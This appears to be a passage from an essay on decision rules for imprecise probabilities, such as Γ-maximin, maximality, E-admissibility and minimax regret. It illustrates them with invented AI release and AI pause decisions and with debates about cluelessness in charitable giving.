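Earlier work reached similar conclusions. According to Singh and colleagues, Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane showed in 2012 that a scoring rule for ranges must either weaken the incentive to be honest or let more precise forecasts dominate some imprecise ones. Mayo-Wilson and Wheeler pointed out in 2015 that this can reward false precision. In 2017 Schoenfield showed that any continuous rule either is trivial or fails in natural decision problems.

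Forecasting tournaments that use proper scores reward people for giving exact numbers, so it is no surprise that their records are full of them.

### Scoring a range with a random weight

Singh and colleagues avoid the problem by involving the person who will use the forecast. This decision-maker needs an aggregation rule, which turns the different expected values in a range into one, for example by averaging them or taking the lowest. The decision-maker uses the rule to choose an action and gives the forecaster a share of the resulting payoff, plus a fixed fee.

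A forecaster who knows the rule in advance never does worse by reporting honestly, but other reports can do just as well. Suppose the forecaster's range is 0.4 to 0.6 and the decision-maker always acts on the midpoint. Reporting exactly 0.5 leads to the same action and the same payment, so the forecaster has no reason to reveal the range. If the decision-maker acts on the worst case instead, some other ranges also earn as much as the honest one.

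The solution is to choose the rule at random after the forecaster has reported. The decision-maker draws a number w between 0 and 1, gives weight w to the lower end of the range and 1 − w to the upper end, and acts on the resulting probability. The forecaster knows how the decision-maker will draw w but not what its value will be.

With a quadratic payoff like the Brier score, we can work out what a dishonest report costs. Suppose the forecaster reports a lower end that is too high by a and an upper end that is too high by b. For a given weight, the expected loss from lying is (wa + (1 − w)b)². If all weights are equally likely, the average loss is

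(a² + ab + b²) / 3

This is zero only when a and b are both zero, so no other report does as well as the honest range. Someone whose range is 0.4 to 0.6 but who reports exactly 0.5 has a = 0.1 and b = −0.1. They lose nothing if the weight is one half, 0.01 if it is 0 or 1, and about 0.003 on average. Singh and colleagues simulated a forecaster with this range. With a fixed weight of one half, reporting 0.5 did as well as reporting the honest range, but with a random weight only the honest range had the highest expected score.

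The method requires the forecaster to value their own prospects, for each possible draw, with the same weight that the decision-maker applies to the report. Someone who refuses to average the probabilities in their range, for the reasons DiGiovanni gives, might not accept this. The method also needs decisions that respond to small differences in probability. The simulation allows any action between 0 and 1, but a company deciding whether to release a model has only a few options, and would usually choose the same one whether the range was 0.4–0.6 or 0.41–0.59.

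Scoring fails for forecasts of a global catastrophe for a simpler reason, which applies to points as well as ranges. If the catastrophe happens, nobody will be around to collect a payment or pay a penalty. A forecaster who cares only about the score should therefore consider only the outcome without a catastrophe, where a reported probability of zero scores best.

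## Decision rules for a set of probabilities, with a worked AI deployment choice

A company has to decide what to do with its model even though it may never learn whether its range for the probability of a catastrophe was any good. If it had a single probability, the standard advice would be to choose the option with the highest expected value. A credal set instead gives each option a range of expected values. Theorists have proposed several rules for choosing between such options, and these rules lead to different choices even in a simple case.

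### An invented release decision

Suppose an AI company has finished a model, and let p be the probability that releasing it immediately would cause a catastrophe. The company's evidence supports only a range for p, from 0.001 to 0.05. A catastrophe would destroy 1,000 units of value, and immediate release would bring a benefit of 10 units. Adding safeguards would reduce the benefit by 3 units and the risk by 80%. A partial rollout to a few customers would bring a benefit of only 2 units, with 7% of the risk of immediate release. Delay would bring no benefit and no risk, which is a generous assumption.

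| Option | Expected value | Lowest (p = 0.05) | Highest (p = 0.001) | Maximum regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Release now | 10 − 1000p | −40 | 9 | 40 |
| Release with safeguards | 7 − 200p | −3 | 6.8 | 3 |
| Partial rollout | 2 − 70p | −1.5 | 1.93 | 7.07 |
| Delay | 0 | 0 | 0 | 9 |

An option's regret at a given p is how far its value falls short of the best option's value at that p. If p is 0.001, immediate release is best and worth 9, so delay has a regret of 9. If p is 0.05, delay is best and worth 0, so immediate release has a regret of 40. Here, each option's regret is highest at one end of the range or the other.

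If the company had an exact value for p, it would choose immediate release below 0.00375, safeguarded release between 0.00375 and 0.035, and delay above 0.035. It would therefore choose safeguarded release across a range whose top is more than nine times its bottom. Partial rollout is never best, because it beats delay only when p is below about 0.029 and beats safeguarded release only when p is above about 0.038.

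Our company's range extends beyond the band at both ends, so it needs a rule:

| Rule | Instruction | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Γ-maximin | Choose the option whose lowest value is highest | Delay |
| Γ-maximax, the optimistic rule | Choose the option whose highest value is highest | Release now |
| Hurwicz | Choose the best weighted average of lowest and highest values | Depends on the weight |
| Minimax regret | Choose the option with the smallest maximum regret | Safeguards |
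| E-admissibility | Permit any option that is best under at least one probability in the set | All but partial rollout |
| Maximality | Exclude an option only if a single alternative is better under every probability in the set | All four permitted |
| Interval dominance | Exclude an option only if its highest value is below another option's lowest | All four permitted |

The Hurwicz rule requires a weight w for the worst case. Immediate release then scores 9 − 49w, safeguarded release scores 6.8 − 9.8w, and delay scores 0. The company should therefore release immediately if w is below about 0.06, release with safeguards if w is between about 0.06 and 0.69, and delay if w is higher.

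Troffaes (2018) proved in *Decision making under uncertainty using imprecise probabilities* that any option Γ-maximax picks is E-admissible, any E-admissible option passes maximality, and any option that passes maximality survives interval dominance. He also proved that an option Γ-maximin picks always passes maximality but needn't be E-admissible. In his example, a coin has a 28% to 70% chance of heads, and one of six options pays 2.35 however the coin lands. Γ-maximin picks that option, even though at every probability in the range some other option has a higher expected value.

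*Archimedean Choice Functions* (2020) explains that when a rule permits several options, they may be impossible to compare on the available information rather than tied.

### When overlapping ranges still settle a choice

A company can sometimes choose between options even when it has only a range of probabilities. In another invented case, the probability of catastrophe is between 0.01 and 0.25, and a costless safeguard would cut it by a fifth under every probability in the set. With the safeguard, the range is 0.008 to 0.2.

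The two ranges overlap almost completely, so interval dominance, which compares only the ranges, excludes neither option. But whatever p is, 0.8p is smaller, so the safeguard is better under every member of the credal set. Maximality therefore requires it, and the other rules in the table choose it too. The company's partial order settles this choice even though it leaves many other questions about the risk open.

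Adding a cost would bring back some of the disagreement. If a catastrophe again meant a loss of 1,000 units, the answer would depend on the rule for any added cost between 2 and 50 units.

The result also depends on the judgment that the safeguard cuts the risk by a fifth, whatever the risk is. If the safeguard might make staff careless, catastrophe could be more likely with it than without it under some members of the set, and the choice would no longer be easy. But the company can make and defend a judgment about the safeguard's effect without knowing whether the original risk was 1% or 25%.

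Interval dominance ignores this kind of judgment because it compares each option's range separately. Troffaes thinks it arguably leaves too many options but finds it useful as a quick first check. Any option it excludes would also fail maximality and E-admissibility, and it takes much less calculation when there are many options.

### The axioms behind Γ-maximin

Γ-maximin's best-known defence is a theorem by Gilboa and Schmeidler (1986), in *Maxmin Expected Utility with a Non-Unique Prior*, which they published in a journal in 1989. They start with a person's preferences between acts and impose these conditions:

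- **Weak order.** The person can compare any two acts, and their preferences are transitive.
- **Continuity.** No act is so good or so bad that a tiny chance of it always outweighs everything else.
- **Monotonicity.** An act whose outcome is at least as good in every state is at least as good overall.
- **Certainty-independence.** Mixing two acts with the same fixed outcome, in the same proportions, doesn't change which act the person prefers.
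- **Uncertainty aversion.** If two acts are equally good, a mixture of them is at least as good as either.

Standard expected utility theory has a stronger independence condition, under which mixing two acts with any third act, even an uncertain one, leaves the preference between them unchanged. To see why Gilboa and Schmeidler weakened it, suppose a ball drawn from an urn is either red or black, and the chance of red is somewhere between 40% and 60%. A bet worth 100 units if the ball is red has a lowest expected value of 40, so a cautious person would rather have 45 for certain. Now suppose a fair coin decides whether the person gets what they chose or a bet worth 100 units if the ball is black.

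If they chose the bet on red, their expected value is now 50 whichever colour comes up. If they chose the 45, their lowest expected value is 42.5. So they should switch to the bet on red, which the stronger condition forbids. Certainty-independence still allows people to value hedging, because the bet on black hedges the bet on red, but a fixed sum of money can't hedge either bet.

Gilboa and Schmeidler proved that preferences meet these conditions exactly when the person ranks acts by their lowest expected utility over some closed, convex set of probabilities. The set is unique unless the person is indifferent between all acts.

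The theorem only partly supports the imprecision reply. It assumes that people can compare any two acts, so a company that relies on it can't also say that release and delay are incomparable. The theorem also derives its set of probabilities from the person's choices, and that set may not match what the person believes. A company that acts on a worst case of 5% may believe that 5% is possible, or it may believe that the worst case is 2% and add a margin for safety.

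*Objective and Subjective Rationality in a Multiple Prior Model* (Gilboa, Maccheroni and colleagues, 2010) keeps the gaps in a company's preferences by separating two standards for a choice. The more demanding standard is that you can convince others the choice is right, which requires the chosen option to have at least as high an expected value as the alternative under every probability in the set, as in Bewley's theorem. The less demanding standard is that others can't convince you the choice is wrong. It uses the same set but settles every comparison by each option's lowest expected value.

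Getting from unanimity to Γ-maximin requires a further axiom, which *Objective rationality* (2016) calls caution. Under this axiom, if you can't show that an uncertain option is at least as good as a certain outcome, you take the certain outcome. The company can't show that safeguarded release is at least as good as the certain 0 from delay, because release is worse whenever p is above 0.035, so caution leads it to delay.

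Γ-maximin judges the uncertain option only by its lowest expected value, however high its highest may be. Suppose better safeguards made the safeguarded release worth 9.9 − 200p, so that its expected value ranged from −0.1 to 9.7. A company that followed Γ-maximin would still delay, giving up a possible expected gain of 9.7 units to avoid a possible expected loss of 0.1. Mogensen (2019), in *Maximal cluelessness*, accepts that rationality may permit such pessimism but finds it hard to believe that rationality requires it.

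### Changing plans and rejecting the rule itself

People who follow Γ-maximin can also make a plan and then abandon it without learning anything surprising, as they would with the 40-cent ticket on heads in White's painted-coin example.

*Making Decisions Using Sets of Probabilities* explains such changes by imagining a bookie who tries to hurt you by choosing a probability from the set. If the bookie has to choose before you see the coin, a plan to buy the ticket whatever you see gains 10 cents on average, whichever probability the bookie chooses. If the bookie can wait until you have seen the coin, they can choose a probability that makes whichever face is showing evidence against heads. Using Γ-maximin amounts to preparing for the first case when you make the plan and for the second when you act.

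One remedy is to make a plan and keep to it. *Implementing Resolute Choice Under Uncertainty* (2013) develops the philosopher Edward McClennen's proposal that a person's present and future selves should cooperate on a plan that suits them all. This can prevent the person from paying to avoid free information, but keeping to the plan may later require them to take an option that Γ-maximin would then rule out. Mogensen reports that Bradley and Steele showed that maximality sometimes permits people to pay to avoid information, in cases where Γ-maximin requires it.

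Γ-maximin can lead to bad sequences of choices, but Pettigrew (2023), in *On choosing how to choose*, thinks this isn't enough to show that it is a bad rule, since a rule that does badly in one situation might make up for it in others. We need a decision rule to weigh the good performances against the bad ones, and to be fair to Γ-maximin we should use Γ-maximin. So Pettigrew asks whether each rule would recommend itself.

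Pettigrew, Campbell-Moore and Konek (2025), in *Choosing How to Choose*, give an example in which Γ-maximin doesn't. It uses Ellsberg's urn, in which a third of the marbles are red and the rest are blue or yellow. You will face one of two choices:

| Choice | Option | Lowest expected value |
|---|---|---|
| A | £10 if red | £3.33 |
| A | £1 for certain, plus £10 if blue | £1.00 |
| B | £10 if blue or yellow | £6.67 |
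| B | £1 for certain, plus £10 if red or yellow | £4.33 |

In each choice, Γ-maximin picks the option without the certain £1. Suppose a fair coin will decide which choice you face, and you have to leave instructions before the toss. If you leave instructions to follow Γ-maximin, you get £10 on red half the time and £10 on blue or yellow the other half, which averages £5 whatever the colour. If you leave instructions to do the opposite, you always get the certain £1, and the rest again averages £5, for an average of £6. So if you use Γ-maximin to choose between the instructions, you will choose not to follow Γ-maximin after the toss.

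Pettigrew argues that no correct rule could do this, because it can't be irrational to use a rule whose verdicts are all correct. A defender could reply that the toss changes the situation. Before it, the two bets on colours hedge each other, and afterwards you hold only one of them. That may excuse a person who faces a single choice, but it is less help to a company writing a policy for future releases, which always has to leave instructions in advance.

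### What the permissive rules permit

Maximality is attractive mainly because it doesn't require arbitrary preferences. If some probabilities in the set favour release and others favour delay, someone who follows the rule prefers neither. Mogensen regards this as a good reason to take the rule seriously, but his main example also shows how few options the rule can exclude.

Mogensen compares two charities. The Make-A-Wish Foundation spends about $7,500 on average to grant a wish to a critically ill child. The Against Malaria Foundation, by one estimate, spends between $757 and $3,197 for each outcome as good as preventing the death of a child under five. But saving lives also affects population, the environment and technology. Mogensen argues that these changes could matter far more over the very long run than the lives themselves, and that we have little idea whether they are good or bad.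 If even one reasonable probability function favours Make-A-Wish, maximality permits a donor who cares only about doing the most good to choose it. Mogensen says he knows of no rule that is better than maximality overall, but he doesn't claim that donors should choose Make-A-Wish.

A sceptic could equally treat the example as an argument against maximality, or against including every conceivable probability function in the set. Either way, a rule that doesn't settle the choice between these charities will often fail to settle whether to release an AI model.

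In the release case, maximality permits all four options, so a company can defend whatever it is already doing. If it has released the model without safeguards, it needn't add them, because they aren't worth their cost when p is below 0.00375. If it has held the model back, it needn't release it. Bewley's inertia assumption would require a company to keep its current option, so two companies with the same evidence could go on doing opposite things indefinitely because they started with different options.

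Maximality also permits the partial rollout, which isn't best at any probability. Troffaes describes a similar problem with the option that pays 2.35 whether the coin lands heads or tails. Choosing at random between two of the other options, with chances of 20% and 80%, gives an expected payoff of 2.4 either way. Maximality excludes the 2.35 option only if this random choice is also one of the available options.

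The release company wouldn't need to randomise. Suppose it could release the model with safeguards to 35% of its customers, and benefits and risks both fell in proportion. That option would be worth 0.35(7 − 200p) = 2.45 − 70p, so it would beat the partial rollout by 0.45 units whatever p is. With this option available, maximality excludes the partial rollout but still permits delay. If partial rollout and delay were the only options, maximality would permit both. Mogensen notes that, under maximality, a new option can eliminate one of two options that were both acceptable without it.

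E-admissibility excludes the partial rollout from the start. Troffaes proves that no random mixture of other options can be better than an E-admissible option under every probability in the set. But E-admissibility is peculiar too, because it permits the partial rollout when compared with any one of the other three options alone, but excludes it when all four are available.

Mogensen counts this sort of result against E-admissibility, because a person's preference between two options shouldn't depend on what else is available. In the release case, though, the result seems right. Safeguarded release beats the partial rollout when p is low, delay beats it when p is high, and at every value of p at least one of them beats it. No comparison of two options could show this. *Extensions of Expected Utility Theory and Some Limitations of Pairwise Comparisons*, by Schervish, Seidenfeld and colleagues,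 contrasts Γ-maximin, maximality and E-admissibility and, as the title suggests, finds limits to comparing options two at a time.

Mogensen's other objection is that E-admissibility rules out the usual preferences in Ellsberg's experiment, since no single probability function supports both. This separates E-admissibility from maximality less than it seems, because, according to Troffaes, the two rules always agree when there are only two options. If Ellsberg's choices come one at a time, both rules permit people to choose the bets with known chances.

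### Regret and the list of options

Minimax regret and Γ-maximin both guard against bad outcomes, and people sometimes confuse them. *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (2026) points out that they lead to the same choice only in special cases. Γ-maximin depends only on how bad an option could be, while minimax regret also depends on what the company could have gotten from the other options.

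Savage suggested minimax regret in his 1954 book, according to Gilboa and Schmeidler. In the release case, it gives the company a sensible reason to choose safeguards, because no other option would have been more than 3 units better for any p in the range. Delay could lose the company 9 units of benefit, which Γ-maximin does not count.

But regret depends on which options are on the list. Suppose we add the option of delaying the release and spending 1 unit on a defence against similar dangers in other companies' models. The defence would be more useful the more dangerous the company's own model is, so let this option be worth 120p − 1, which is −0.88 at the bottom of the range and 5 at the top.

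| Option | Maximum regret before | Maximum regret after |
|---|---|---|
| Release now | 40 | 45 |
| Release with safeguards | 3 | 8 |
| Partial rollout | 7.07 | 7.07 |
| Delay | 9 | 9 |
| Delay and build the defence | not listed | 9.88 |

Adding the new option changes the company's choice from safeguarded release to partial rollout, even though the company doesn't choose the new option. The best option at p = 0.05 is now worth 5 instead of 0, which raises the regret of safeguarded release there. Partial rollout has its maximum regret at the other end of the range, where the defence isn't worth having.

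This is also a practical problem, because someone who wanted a different decision could get it by proposing an option that they knew the company would reject. Γ-maximin and the Hurwicz rule don't have this weakness, because they score each option only on its own values. The company would still delay under Γ-maximin after someone suggested the defence.

### Does a rule bring the hidden number back?

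Someone who believes in hidden numbers may think that a company can't avoid them by adopting one of these rules, and for the original four options they have a good case. None of those options gets better as p rises, so each has its lowest value at p = 0.05 and its highest at p = 0.001. Γ-maximin therefore gives the same ranking as a point estimate of 0.05, and Γ-maximax gives the same ranking as a point estimate of 0.001.

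Something similar is true of the Hurwicz rule. A weight of w on the worst case gives the same ranking as a point estimate of

0.001 + 0.049w

With equal weights, for example, the company acts as if p were 0.0255. Anyone who knew its range and weight could work out that figure, so keeping the weight private would be hiding a number in a fairly literal sense.

That number still needn't be the company's credence. If the weight is 0.7, the company values the release options as if p were about 3.5%. But the defence project is worth most when p is high, so its worst case is at the bottom of the range. The company therefore values it as if p were about 1.6%. No single value of p would produce both valuations. Only a weight of one half gives the same figure for both, and then the Hurwicz rule is hard to distinguish from using the midpoint of the range as a point estimate.

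A company that follows minimax regret may not be acting on any probability. With the defence on the list, it chooses the partial rollout, which isn't best at any value of p, so an analyst who looked for a hidden probability behind that choice wouldn't find one.

E-admissibility and maximality can require a number for a series of decisions, even though they don't supply one for a single decision. Suppose the company has two identical models with the same unknown p, and that the values of the two decisions add up. If the company considers each decision separately, E-admissibility permits it to release one model immediately and delay the other. Together, those choices are worth 10 − 1000p. Releasing both with safeguards is worth 14 − 400p, which is more at every p. The company went wrong by acting as if p were below 0.00375 for one model and above 0.035 for the other.

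Pettigrew and colleagues prove a more general result about people who choose in advance how to handle decisions they might face. If they treat which decision they will face as irrelevant to the state of the world, E-admissibility permits only strategies that fit a single probability function from the set. Maximality imposes the same requirement if they also have exact probabilities for a wide enough variety of possible decisions. Often they can't even pick at random from the options the rule permits. Pettigrew argued in a 2023 draft that nearly all rules for imprecise probabilities undermine themselves. The later paper drops this claim for E-admissibility and maximality and examines how a person who must choose in this way differs from someone with an exact credence.

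The company can still act on one probability in its set without giving up the others, as with the trader's 50-cent cut-off. Any figure between 0.00375 and 0.035 would lead it to release both models with safeguards, so it would have no reason to claim that the one it used is its estimate of the risk.

The company has to justify its choice of rule or weight, and evidence about the model won't do that. It might be tempted to try several weights and keep one that gives the decision it already wanted. *how to not do decision theory backwards* argues that feeling that an act is right is not a reason to do it, because the feeling amounts to a claim that there are good reasons, and those have to come from the situation itself. On that view, the company can't defend a weight of 0.6 on the grounds that it leads to release. Even people who reject the idea of hidden probabilities should want the company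 to publish its rule and any weights, because nobody can check the decision from the range alone.

Sometimes a little more evidence makes the choice of rule unimportant. If the company could narrow its range for p to between 0.004 and 0.03, safeguarded release would be best under every probability in the set, and every rule in the table except interval dominance would pick it. The company would only have to establish that p lies between the break-even probabilities of 0.00375 and 0.035, which it could do without knowing whether the risk was nearer 1% or 3%.

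## Choices where every option may lead to catastrophe

Some precautions are worth taking across a very wide range of probabilities because they cost so little compared with the loss they prevent. Suppose a precaution costs 1 unit and is certain to prevent a loss of 10,000 units, so that it breaks even at a probability of 0.0001. If the evidence puts the probability of the loss anywhere between 0.001 and 0.25, the precaution brings an expected gain of between 9 and 2,499 units. Two assessors whose estimates differ by a factor of 250 could therefore both favour it, and every decision rule described so far, including interval dominance, recommends it.

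Even a partly effective precaution is worth taking at every probability in the range, as long as it removes more than a tenth of the risk.

But the assessor needs a lower bound above zero. Someone who rates the risk "low", and means only that its probability is below 1 in 1,000, hasn't ruled out a probability of zero, at which the precaution wastes 1 unit. That person could refuse the precaution under maximality, which excludes an option only if a single alternative is better under every probability in the set. Comparing the loss with thirteen heads in a row, which has a probability of about 0.00012, would settle the matter, since anyone who thinks the loss is more likely than that should take the precaution.

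### An argument from a 1% chance

In *High-stakes uncertainty warrants caution and research*, the philosopher Chappell reasons about AI in a similar way. Chappell argues that humanity will eventually develop artificial superintelligence (AI far more capable than people), and that we should allow at least a 1% chance of this happening within five years. On this view, we can't be confident that humanity would survive it for long, and even slower progress could gradually leave people with no control over their future. Chappell concludes that AI risk warrants urgent research and precautionary measures.

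This argument needs only a lower bound on the probability of catastrophe. The 1% is the chance of the technology, so it has to be multiplied by the chance that humanity would not survive it. If "can't be confident" means that this second chance is at least one in ten, the probability of catastrophe is at least 0.001, the bottom of the range in the example above.

One reader objected that the chance of superintelligence in any given decade is far below 1%, because existing AI methods aren't leading to it. That estimate looks much less plausible now that AI has progressed faster than most of the forecasts Todd reviewed. The reader's other objection, which doesn't depend on the probability, is that most AI safety research has no measurable effect on the risk, and that governments can't regulate a technology that doesn't exist yet except by banning AI research, which would be harmful. Chappell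 admitted not knowing enough about safety research to judge this, and had left open what form the precautions should take.

The second objection is serious for break-even reasoning. If a precaution that costs 1 unit removes only 1% of the risk, its break-even probability rises from 0.0001 to 0.01, which is well inside the range. If the precaution also adds a 0.001 chance of another disaster of the same size, it does more harm than good at the bottom of the range, even if it removes the original risk entirely. Chappell's argument is therefore a good reason to find out which measures work, but a weaker reason to adopt any particular one.

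### A pause that could backfire

In DiGiovanni's example, pausing AI development might reduce the risk of catastrophe or increase it. A pause could help safety research catch up and give governments time to prepare. But researchers might spend it studying models too different from the dangerous ones for their results to apply. Computing power could accumulate in the meantime, so that progress jumped once the pause ended. Cautious developers might also obey the pause while reckless ones carried on. DiGiovanni offers the case as an illustration and is not sure that we should suspend judgment about it.

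Suppose the probability that a pause would help is between 0.45 and 0.65. To make the stakes symmetric, suppose a pause that helped would lower the risk of existential catastrophe, such as human extinction, by 1 percentage point, and one that backfired would raise it by 1 point. If the probability of helping is q, the expected reduction in risk is

q − (1 − q) = 2q − 1 percentage points

Over the range of probabilities, this varies from −0.1 to +0.3. The pause is better under some of these probabilities and worse under others, so maximality permits either choice.

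Raising the stakes doesn't help in the pause example, because it multiplies the possible benefit and the possible harm equally, so the break-even probability stays at 0.5. In the first example, a bigger loss would have lowered the break-even probability.

Γ-maximin, which picks the option with the best worst case, isn't much better, because both options have a terrible worst case. Suppose the risk of catastrophe without a pause is between 1% and 25%. The result then depends on how this risk is related to the chance that a pause would help:

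| Where the risk is 25%, the chance that a pause helps is | Highest risk without a pause | Highest risk with a pause | Choice under Γ-maximin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.45 | 25% | 25.1% | Don't pause |
| 0.65 | 25% | 24.7% | Pause |

Publishing only the two ranges would leave out the judgment that decides between the options. If the evidence allowed any probability of catastrophe from 0 to 1 under both options, their worst cases would be equally bad and Γ-maximin would give a tie.

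Minimax regret favours the pause, because pausing could raise the expected risk by at most 0.1 points but could lower it by 0.3 points.

Under maximality, the range still affects how much evidence would settle the question. Evidence about 1.22 times as likely if a pause would help than if it would backfire is enough to raise the whole range to at least 0.5. Lowering the whole range to 0.5 or below takes evidence about 1.86 times as likely if a pause would backfire than if it would help. But DiGiovanni warns that we may be able to research only some of the considerations, and that the rest could keep the answer indeterminate no matter how well we understood the ones we researched.

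Someone still has to decide whether to support a pause. DiGiovanni suggests choosing on grounds other than total consequences, such as a duty to stop atrocities that are already happening or a rule against certain kinds of harm. This fits the imprecision reply because choosing this way doesn't reveal a belief about whether a pause would help. It helps less when an official's only reason for considering a pause is to prevent a catastrophe.

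### Cluelessness about ordinary good deeds

Mogensen argues that the same problem affects choices that seem much easier, such as the earlier choice between granting sick children's wishes and preventing malaria. An action goes on having effects for as long as there is a future. Mogensen retells a priest's story about a colleague who, as a boy, had rescued another boy, supposedly Adolf Hitler, from drowning in the Danube.

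People usually answer that we can't know in advance which options will lead to catastrophe, so we should go by expected value. Mogensen replies that we often lack the evidence for the probabilities this requires. For example, bed nets save children from malaria, but parents may have fewer children when more of them survive, and studies disagree about whether the population grows as a result. A larger population might strain the environment, or it might produce more inventions. Any of these changes could slightly raise or lower the chance of human extinction.

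Even very small changes in that chance matter. Mogensen cites a conservative estimate by the philosopher Nick Bostrom that cutting the risk of extinction by a millionth of a percentage point is worth at least 100 million lives. At that rate, an action that saves one life does no good overall if it also raises the probability of extinction by 1 in 10 quadrillion. Nobody could show that a donation doesn't raise it by that much, so a reasonable credal set will include some probability function that favours the wish. Maximality therefore doesn't require donors to prefer the nets.

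Mogensen doubts that donors would have to prefer work on AI or biological risks either, because nobody can observe how well such work succeeds over such long periods. E-admissibility, which permits only options that are best under some probability in the set, might exclude granting wishes. For instance, if nets were harmful because they increased the population, paying for family planning might do more good than granting wishes. But Mogensen isn't sure that there is such a reliable alternative for each possible harm.

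The weak point is the claim that a reasonable credal set must be so wide. Mogensen says he can't prove it and relies on intuition, and he is inclined to think the usual rankings of charities are correct anyway. But if the claim is right, it also threatens the case for the cheap precaution at the start. That case was easy only because we assumed the precaution had no effects besides its cost and the loss it prevented.

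One entry in a 2026 essay competition about these arguments proposed assigning zero value to effects we can't assess. The competition was held on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site for people who try to do as much good as they can. DiGiovanni, one of the judges, replied that not knowing whether the unknown effects are good or bad is no reason to think they exactly cancel out. If they did, learning of one more effect would upset the balance. DiGiovanni thinks everyday beliefs are imprecise too, but that everyday decisions are usually the same whichever probability in the range we use.

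### The case against maximality

Other entries in the competition accepted ranges of probabilities but rejected maximality. One argued that maximality depends only on the ends of a range, so it treats a range of 0.45 to 0.65 as evenly balanced even though the range leans towards the view that a pause would help. The verdict is the same as for a credence of exactly 0.5, but it responds differently to evidence. Someone with a credence of 0.5 would support a pause after the slightest favourable evidence, while someone with this range would need the factor of 1.22 worked out above.

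A different entry objected that maximality lets one doubtful probability at the edge of a range make a choice indeterminate, even if almost the whole range favours one option. DiGiovanni concedes that the edge is vague. The entry proposed ignoring a small margin at each end. That would help in close cases, but in the pause example we would have to ignore a quarter of the range at each end before the rest favoured a pause. The entry's author expects many comparisons about the far future to remain indeterminate. A reader asked for an example of any action that the trimmed rule would recommend.

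A third entry argued that we should choose an option that is uniquely best under at least one probability function. As noted earlier for E-admissibility, an option that is never best loses to some random mixture of others. Jesse Clifton, another judge, disliked having to prefer a coin toss between two options to a third option when neither of the two is preferable to the third. Once the coin had landed, you would no longer have a reason to prefer the option it selected. The proposal rules out neither option in the pause example, because pausing and not pausing are each uniquely best for some probabilities in the range.

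The most ambitious alternative is in *defusing cluelessness with degrees of justification*, which argues that one option can be better than another to a greater or lesser degree. Some probability functions are more plausible than others, but there is no sharp line between those we should consider and those we shouldn't, so a verdict shouldn't change abruptly when someone moves the line slightly. One simple rule of this kind ranks options by the midpoint of their range of expected values, though the entry's author doesn't firmly endorse it. The pause's expected reduction in risk has a midpoint of +0.1 points, so the rule ranks it above doing nothing.

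One of the judges pointed out that adding the same background consequences to both options can reverse this ranking. The entry's author gave an example with four probability functions:

| | First | Second | Third | Fourth | Midpoint of range |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | 0 |
| B | 0 | 0 | 0 | −2 | −1 |
| A with background | 0 | −2 | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| B with background | −1 | −1 | 1 | −1 | 0 |

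The background is worth −1, −1, 1 and 1 under the four functions, whichever option you choose. It doesn't change the difference between A and B under any function, but adding it gives B the higher midpoint instead of A. The author replies that we are comparing expectations about total outcomes, which the background does affect. That is hard to accept for a policy on AI. The background might be the risk of a nuclear war that a pause wouldn't affect, and it would be odd if that risk could reverse the case for pausing.

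We could avoid the reversal by using the midpoint of the range of differences between two options instead, but the ranking can then be circular. Suppose A is worth 1, 1 and −2 under three probability functions, B is worth −1, 2 and −1, and C is worth 0 under all three. A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each by a midpoint of 0.5.

In the discussion of *defusing cluelessness with degrees of justification*, DiGiovanni raised a more basic worry: when we weigh all the possible consequences of an action, including those we haven't thought of, we may have no reason to think that the best case is further from zero than the worst case. The midpoint would then be as indeterminate as everything else. The author replied that a graded rule would leave far fewer cases undecided, and that the arguments for the most promising strategies are stronger than those against them.

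The choice between a midpoint rule and maximality depends mainly on what a credal set represents. One commenter thought that each function in the set is just one admissible way to represent our information, so we have no reason to give the middle more weight than the edges. If that is right, a midpoint rule relies on information we don't have. If plausibility does come in degrees, maximality ignores them, but then we have to say something about those degrees.

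### Confidence that rises with the stakes

The economist Brian Hill's rule uses degrees of confidence without turning them into probabilities. In *Climate Change Assessments*, Bradley, Helgeson and Hill illustrate it with the reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which often attach a level of confidence to a range of probabilities. The panel has high confidence, for instance, that doubling the carbon dioxide in the air is extremely unlikely to warm the world by less than 1°C in the long run. It has only medium confidence that warming of more than 6°C is very unlikely (a probability of at most 10%).

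In Hill's model, a person has several nested credal sets. The smallest contains their best estimates, and they are more confident that the larger ones include the right probability. Higher stakes require more confidence, and the person applies a rule such as Γ-maximin to the smallest set that provides enough. They could rely on the 10% limit for extreme warming when making a minor decision, but would have to allow for a higher probability when making a major one.

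Bradley and colleagues think this captures a reasonable kind of caution. You might get on a bus without a ticket when the chance of being caught is small and uncertain, but refuse to build a nuclear plant near a town when the chance of an accident is just as small and uncertain. Expected utility and Γ-maximin treat the two decisions alike if the losses and gains in one are 100,000 times those in the other.

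For decisions about existential risk, the rule requires the widest sets of probabilities. Suppose that in the first example, high confidence requires a range of 0.00005 to 0.5 instead of 0.001 to 0.25. The bottom of the range is now below the break-even probability, so not every probability in the range favours the precaution. Γ-maximin still recommends it, because the worst case without the precaution is much worse than the worst case with it. In the pause example, a wider range adds bad possibilities to both options. Stakes-based caution therefore works well when one option is clearly the safe one, but we don't know whether a pause is.

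Hill's rule requires only an order of confidence, so it doesn't bring back a second-order probability. Bradley and colleagues reject rules that multiply expected values by numerical confidence weights, for much the same reason that DiGiovanni refuses to average the members of a set. But someone using Hill's rule still has to decide where each set ends, how to measure the stakes and how much confidence given stakes require. These decisions aren't probabilities of catastrophe, but together they determine which probability someone who uses Γ-maximin will act on.

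The model can also be hard to apply. *The IPCC Uncertainty Framework* argues that the panel couldn't apply a version of it coherently, and that trying to could mislead readers. Bradley, Helgeson and Hill (2025) replied to this criticism in *Navigating confidence–precision trade-offs in assessment*.

### Good enough on most probabilities

Researchers at the RAND Corporation, an American policy institute, developed another approach around 2000. They use computer simulations to test policies against very many possible futures, and look for policies that do reasonably well in most of them. Mogensen and Thorstad, in *Tough enough?*, examine the rule behind this approach, called robust satisficing. For a credal set, the rule is to choose the option whose expected value is satisfactory under the largest share of the probability functions.

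They compare the rule to approval voting, in which people vote for every candidate they find acceptable. An older rule, the management scientist Martin Starr's domain criterion, is more like an ordinary election. Each probability function counts as one vote, for the option it ranks highest, so similar options can split the vote. Suppose 60% of voters prefer a climate policy that combines taxes and subsidies, and 40% prefer taxes alone. If someone replaces the combined policy with two slightly different versions, each may get 30%, and taxes alone will win with 40%. A proposal for an AI pause could lose in the same way if it were split into six-month and seven-month versions.

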